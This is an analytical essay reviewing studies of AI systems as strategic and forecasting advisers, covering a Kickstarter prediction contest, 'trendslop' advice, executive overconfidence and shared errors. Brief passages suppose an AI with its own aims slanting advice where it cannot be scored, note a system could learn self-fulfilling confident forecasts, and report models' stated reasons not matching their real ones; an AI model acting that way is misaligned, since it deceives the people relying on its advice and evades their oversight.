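The best evidence for deferring to AI systems on strategy comes from the crowdfunding contest that Csaszar and colleagues ran in autumn 2025. They took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter and had launched after every model's training cutoff. GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous 500-word summary that left out the amount raised so far and any public comments. Forecasters then predicted which of two projects would raise more. The researchers archived every prediction publicly before anyone knew the results.

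Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. Together, 346 managers covered the same 870 comparisons, making three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera so that they could not use AI.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the real ranking | Share of the top five's money captured |
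|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | Over 83% |
| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | Over 83% for eleven of them |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | Under 50% |

A correlation of 0.74 means Gemini put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. For the best investor, the paper gives 67% in its detailed results and about 60% elsewhere. The 67% figure fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

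The best model clearly beat the managers (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063), and picking the best of 19 models after the event inflates the top score more than picking the best of three people. Still, a model chosen at random would have scored about 0.51 on average, slightly better than the best investor, whom nobody could have identified in advance either.

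The last column shows the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money raised by the real top five. Random picks would capture 18.9%. By this measure, the managers did about as well as the good models and much better than any investor. One project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so the score probably depended mostly on whether a forecaster picked that project.

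Combined human and AI rankings did not beat the best model's. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. The researchers combined the rankings afterwards, and nobody discussed a project with a model. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person's final check makes a good machine forecast worse.

### What crowdfunding leaves out

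Ranking proposals is part of strategy. An investment firm sifting through hundreds of pitches does something similar, and Csaszar and colleagues suggest using models as a first filter there. But in the contest, someone had already listed the options and summarised them in one format, the result came within weeks, and the forecasters had no influence on it. A company entering a new market has to consider how its rivals will respond and whether its own staff can carry out the plan. For Shell in 1972, choosing between two refinery sites would have resembled the contest, but working out whether either refinery would have enough oil would not.

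In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, Csaszar says the tournament result is not yet the equivalent of the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, partly because nobody knows who the best human strategist is. Allen and McDonald found that models made better decisions than people in business simulations, which also had well-defined payoffs.

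In a debate among strategy scholars, Csaszar (2026) argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that it can, provided that people make strategy verifiable. Csaszar does not expect this to come from chief executives asking a chatbot for the firm's next move. An essay with the same title predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. That seems likely, and the risk is that an organisation that delegates the measurable questions to AI may start treating them as the important ones.

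### Similar advice for different companies

Models look much weaker when someone asks them what a company should do. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, had seven AI systems choose a side in seven common trade-offs:

- exploring new markets or getting more out of existing ones
- central control or local autonomy
- short-term or long-term performance
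- competing with rivals or collaborating with them
- radical or incremental innovation
- a distinctive product or a standard one at low cost
- using technology to replace workers or to help them

Romasanta and colleagues ran each choice 50 times per system. Almost every system favoured the long term, the distinctive product and helping workers. Only the first trade-off really divided the systems. They call this "trendslop", meaning advice that follows management fashion instead of the company's situation. They attribute it to training text in which words like "collaboration" have pleasant associations and words like "commoditization" do not.

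They then tested whether better instructions would help, using more than 15,000 further trials with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Asking for pros and cons, promising a reward or telling the model that it was the manager changed the preference for distinctive products and for helping workers by less than 2%. On the other five trade-offs, the changes averaged 22%, but most of that came from swapping the order of the two options. In another 15,000 trials, describing different kinds of organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a Chinese firm, in varying detail shifted the answers by only 11% on average, sometimes towards the usual preference and sometimes away from it.

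The effect of order is a fault, because the better strategy can't depend on which one the user types first. The consistent preferences are harder to judge. If four out of five companies should sell a distinctive product, a model that always recommends one will be right 80% of the time but useless to a discount retailer. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs, but their article doesn't describe a test on companies for which the right answer was known. A better test would use pairs of companies that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether customers can tell the products apart, and check whether the advice changes.

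When the model did not have to choose, it often recommended both options. The researchers call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that pursues both low costs and a premium product may achieve neither.

The contest and the trendslop study tested models of about the same age, but on different tasks, so their results are compatible. The contest gave the models detailed descriptions of two projects and asked which would raise more money. The trendslop study asked which of two principles a company should follow, and often said little about the company. A planner would be safer asking a model to compare two specific proposals than asking it for a strategy.

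*Mean Articulation Machines* goes further and argues that the architecture of language models prevents them from making scientific or strategic breakthroughs. Two results in 2026 refuted the claim about science. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, as Daily Baltic reported, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Anthropic's Claude. These results are only weak evidence that language models can make strategic breakthroughs, because mathematicians can check a proof, whereas a new strategy may take years to succeed or fail.

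### The Nvidia experiment

Consulting a model can worsen people's judgement. *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that participants first saw a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then forecast again.

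Participants who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

Since higher forecasts did worse and lower ones did better, the price must generally have ended below what participants first expected. The experiment covered only one company's shares, so it can't separate good judgement from luck. If Nvidia's share price had risen sharply that month, the same optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate.

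Other research makes luck a less likely explanation. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues found that language models extend recent share-price trends too far, even though individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. In Markus’ Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Green said that careful prompting reduced the extrapolation only modestly. The models showed these biases even though they could describe them correctly.

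The version of ChatGPT in the Nvidia experiment had no live market data, so a current system with search might do better. It is less clear that executives would be more sceptical of it.

### How an assistant affects its users

A general chatbot may encourage people to accept its answers, but a better-designed assistant might make them think. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a trial of this idea with 976 managers in December 2024. Each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success, and then revised it. One group worked alone, another could use GPT-4o, and a third used Aristotle, a system built on GPT-4o that sends each request to a specialised assistant, which either helps develop a theory of the business or explains the method.

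| Change compared with working alone | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Managers' confidence (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Experts' rating of quality (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 (not significant) |

Both assistants made managers more confident, but on average only the ordinary chatbot improved their plans. Experienced managers wrote better plans with Aristotle without becoming overconfident, while participants with doctorates became more sure of plans that had not improved. The assistant's design mattered, but Aristotle, which was designed to support reasoning, helped only some people, and users of both assistants reported a greater tendency to over-rely on AI afterwards. The trial therefore only partly supports Csaszar and colleagues,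 who cite it as showing that an assistant's design determines whether people evaluate its answers critically or delegate passively. It used only three of Aristotle's ten assistants and a fairly simple problem, so the full system might do better.

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports an experiment in which 348 people predicted which start-up would do better, with or without a language model and with or without time pressure. The model changed which factors they considered, but not how accurate they were. Those who used it felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of the analysis.

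*AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* describes an experiment on "cognitive surrender", which means accepting an AI's answer without scrutiny. Correct AI answers raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and deliberately wrong ones lowered it by 15. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its answer without scrutiny in 73% of cases and properly overrode it in 20%. They became more confident with AI even though half its answers were wrong.

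By those figures, using the AI improves accuracy on average whenever it is right more than 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5% of the time. Even in this experiment, people with AI scored about five points higher than those without it. Deferring to a mediocre adviser can therefore help on average, but people who can't tell good answers from bad ones can be misled whenever the adviser is wrong.

The systems used in these experiments are at least a year old, and some are much older. AI teams have since performed about as well as strong human forecasters in live tournaments, so the results on accuracy may well understate how accurate current systems are. The results on confidence may hold for longer, because people could trust a more impressive system even more.

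### The cost of ignoring a better forecaster

Ignoring a better forecaster leads to mistakes, though discussions of deference tend to focus on the times when the machine is wrong. Suppose a model orders 79% of pairs correctly and an investor orders 67% correctly, as in the Kickstarter contest. Suppose also that their errors are independent. In 100 comparisons they would disagree on about 40, and the model would be right in 26 of these and the investor in 14. An investor who always overrode the model would make 12 more mistakes than one who never did. Overriding the model helps only if the investor can tell which disagreements the model has wrong.

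People often override algorithms for poor reasons. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make small errors and went back to less accurate human judgement. People were much more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its answers slightly. A planning team could therefore allow small, recorded adjustments and require a written reason for large ones.

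In a test, the forecasting systems FutureSearch and Preseen gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting money and effort into such a treaty, and decided that the question was too unusual to trust the systems on. That may be right, since AI experts have sometimes forecast AI progress better than superforecasters. But Alexander admits to rejecting the systems the first time they seriously contradicted a strongly held view. Anyone can call a question unusual after seeing an unwelcome forecast, so planners should decide which questions they will defer on before they see the answers.

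Even if the forecast of a 1% chance is right, the work could be worthwhile. The treaty could be so valuable that a small increase in its chance would justify the work.

### Shared errors

If many organisations consult similar models, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose ten ports each decide whether to expand, and each port's planners have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. On average two ports get it wrong, and all ten do so about once in ten million cases. If all ten instead follow one model that is wrong 10% of the time, on average only one port gets it wrong, but all ten do so in one case out of ten. Each port therefore has good reason to defer to the model, even though the country's trade becomes more fragile when they all do.

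The best reply is that human planners were never independent. They read the same news and hire the same consultants, and in 1972 most of the oil industry expected plentiful oil without any help from AI. The added risk depends on whether using models would make planners' errors more alike than they already are. Models did seem more alike than people in the Kickstarter contest, where most versions of GPT-5 ranked the projects very similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97, while the investors agreed only modestly with one another. But some of the investors' disagreement was probably random error, which protects an industry from failing all at once but doesn't help any single company.

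*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* cites Doshi and Hauser, who found that writers with AI help produced texts that were more creative but more similar to one another. Companies' strategies could converge in the same way if they rely on AI, and strategy often depends on being different from competitors. If every retailer follows AI advice to offer a premium product, selling cheap goods may be the better opportunity.

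### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about a company, unlike one about the weather, can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of going bankrupt if a widely trusted AI system publishes a forecast of 0%, and each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast scares off enough lenders to raise the real risk by eight points.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of bankruptcy | Expected Brier score |
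|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A 50% forecast is the only one that matches the resulting risk, but it gets the worst expected score. The Brier score is proper only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Here it rewards extreme forecasts, and rewards ruining the firm as much as saving it. A system trained on such scores could learn to make confident statements that come true because people believe them.

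In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) raises a related worry about who controls these systems, citing the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the surest way to predict what people will do is to make them do it.

The best reply, from Sarma and colleagues, is that forecasts have always affected events and that the effect can be useful. Moore's law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips and became a shared target, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate their plans. A private forecast for one port also has little effect on events. The danger grows with the number of people who act on the same published forecast, so a system's influence matters as much as its accuracy.

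### Loss of skill

Planners who stop practising may lose the ability to check an AI system or manage without it. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to having it write an essay, because the user misses the thinking involved in drafting. Scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through difficult possibilities together. Tetlock and two co-authors also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation, a benefit people don't get from reading an AI's answer.

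The evidence that relying on AI reduces skill is weaker. Allwork.Space's *AI Reliance Undermines Confidence At Work, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that six in ten workers said AI "did most of the thinking", and that those who challenged its answers kept more confidence in themselves. But confidence is different from skill, and people who were already confident may be more inclined to challenge AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that training with AI can help people learn when human partners are scarce, but may not expose them to the odd human mistakes that teach strategic insight.

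Some skills may not be worth keeping. If investors rank ventures barely better than chance, little is lost when they leave the ranking to an AI system. This argument is fair for routine ranking but much less convincing for long-range strategy, because people would need their own judgement most when old patterns break and the system's record is no longer a reliable guide. None of the experiments in this section followed people for long enough to measure any loss of skill.

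### Values in the choice of goals

A forecast alone can't determine a decision. Suppose a flood barrier costs £10 million, and a system correctly gives a 10% chance of the flood it would prevent. The barrier is worth building if the flood would do more than £100 million of damage. An official who counts only property might put the damage at £60 million and reject the barrier, while another who also counts deaths and lost homes might put it at £150 million and build it. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AI policy, where a government official and a venture capitalist could accept identical forecasts and still disagree about what to do.

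Strategic advice can hide value judgments. When a model recommends long-term growth and keeping workers, its advice depends on a judgment about whose interests matter, even if it is presented as business sense. The Kickstarter contest also involved a value judgment, because it defined success as money raised rather than, for example, delivering a product that works.

Alexander proposes keeping the two apart. If a user asked how to vote, an AI would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and leave the user to choose. This would be better than a recommendation, but it doesn't remove values entirely, because somebody still has to decide which consequences to describe. If the AI covers growth and inflation but not prison conditions, the user may never consider them.

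### Responsibility

When a strategy fails, shareholders or voters need someone to hold to account. Romasanta and colleagues argue that leadership means making hard choices under uncertainty and taking responsibility for them, and that AI cannot do this. If a manager follows a system's advice and the strategy fails, the developer can say that the manager made the decision, while the manager can defend it by citing the system's better record.

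Csaszar and colleagues answer that AI could make decisions easier to examine. A model can write down its reasons before it chooses, so other people can inspect and dispute them, which they can't do with an executive's gut feeling. This is an advantage if the written reasons are the ones behind the choice, but they may not be. In Li and colleagues' tests on past events, models almost never mentioned the later events that were evidently influencing their forecasts.

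Managers already rely on consultants while remaining responsible for their decisions, and the same arrangement could work for AI. One named person would record what the system advised, whether they followed it and why. This arrangement gets harder if the system performs so well that refusing its advice looks negligent, because the person who has to decide may then have little practical freedom to refuse.

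### Whose interests the advice serves

An AI adviser that forecasts accurately could still serve someone else's interests. Alexander suggests that a technology company might bias its system, or a government might require it to, so that different countries' systems would give different forecasts. A more speculative worry is that a system could have aims of its own. Such a system would have good reason to slant its advice only where people can't score it, so a perfect record on monthly questions would not reveal the bias. Long-range strategy would give it the most opportunity to do this.

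An AI system's forecasts can be biased without anyone intending it. Boing Boing's *Harvard* describes a study by Charles Wang of Harvard Business School in which ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek assessed about 5,000 Chinese companies. ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and its errors were 13% larger, probably because its training data had missed much of the negative coverage in the Chinese press.

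Alexander proposes letting many AI systems bet against one another in prediction markets. A biased system would lose money to a more accurate one, and users could follow the market price without trusting any single developer. This should work well for elections and interest rates. It would work less well for a question about 2045, because traders would wait two decades to be paid. It also can't correct a bias that all the systems share.

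### Rules for using AI advice

Several of the papers propose rules for benefiting from AI advice without deferring to it blindly, but few of these rules have been properly tested.

| Rule | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Record one's own view before asking | Two experiments required it of everyone, so they show only that it isn't enough |
| Discuss the AI's answer with colleagues | Discussion alone helped in the Nvidia experiment, but no group combined it with AI |
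| Ask for the best case for the opposite strategy | Romasanta and colleagues recommend it but report no test |
| Use forecasts to structure scenarios | Sarma and colleagues recommend it but report no test |
| Consult several independent models | Yes, for averaged rankings, which rarely beat the best model |
| Defer only on question types with a track record | Partly, since the Kickstarter models kept roughly the same order on new projects |

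Recording its own view before consulting an AI takes a team little effort and lets it see how much the AI changed that view. But everyone in the Nvidia experiment made a private forecast first, and the ChatGPT users still became less accurate. The managers in the food-waste trial also wrote a plan before they saw an assistant. A proper test of this step would have half the participants skip it. Keeping the recorded view from the model also seems wise because, as Alexander notes, a chatbot may infer what the user thinks and repeat it.

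Planners who use forecasts to structure scenarios treat a probability as a reason to examine a possibility, rather than as the answer. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely without first agreeing on its probability. If a system gives a 15% chance that a port's traffic will fall by 2045, the port's planners would work out what could cause the fall and which parts of the terminal they could postpone. This limits the harm from a wrong number, since the scenario is still worth considering if the true chance is 8% or 25%. It offers less protection if the system gives an important possibility no chance or never mentions it.

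Averaging the rankings of several models helped little in the Kickstarter contest. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, a gain small enough to be chance, and combining all the models did worse than using Gemini alone. For strategy, disagreement between models may be more useful than their average. An investor who saw the gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies would have known that at least one of them was missing something.

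The best-supported rule is to defer to a system only where it has a track record, but it's easy to apply this rule too loosely. General ability is a poor substitute for a record on the task itself. Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models in the Kickstarter contest, although they were among the leading systems on most common benchmarks. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the contest with 26 new projects, the models' standings in the two rounds correlated at 0.54, so past performance was a useful but far from perfect guide.

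A forecasting record should also match the new question in subject, horizon and available information. Suppose a port asks a system every quarter to forecast whether traffic will rise in the next one. After five years, the port will have 20 scored forecasts. With the same variation between questions as in the earlier calculation, 20 forecasts are enough to detect a gap in Brier score of about 0.09 between the system and the port's own planners. The port could therefore identify a bad system but could not distinguish a good one from a slightly better one. It would still have no record of how well the system forecasts traffic as far ahead as 2045.
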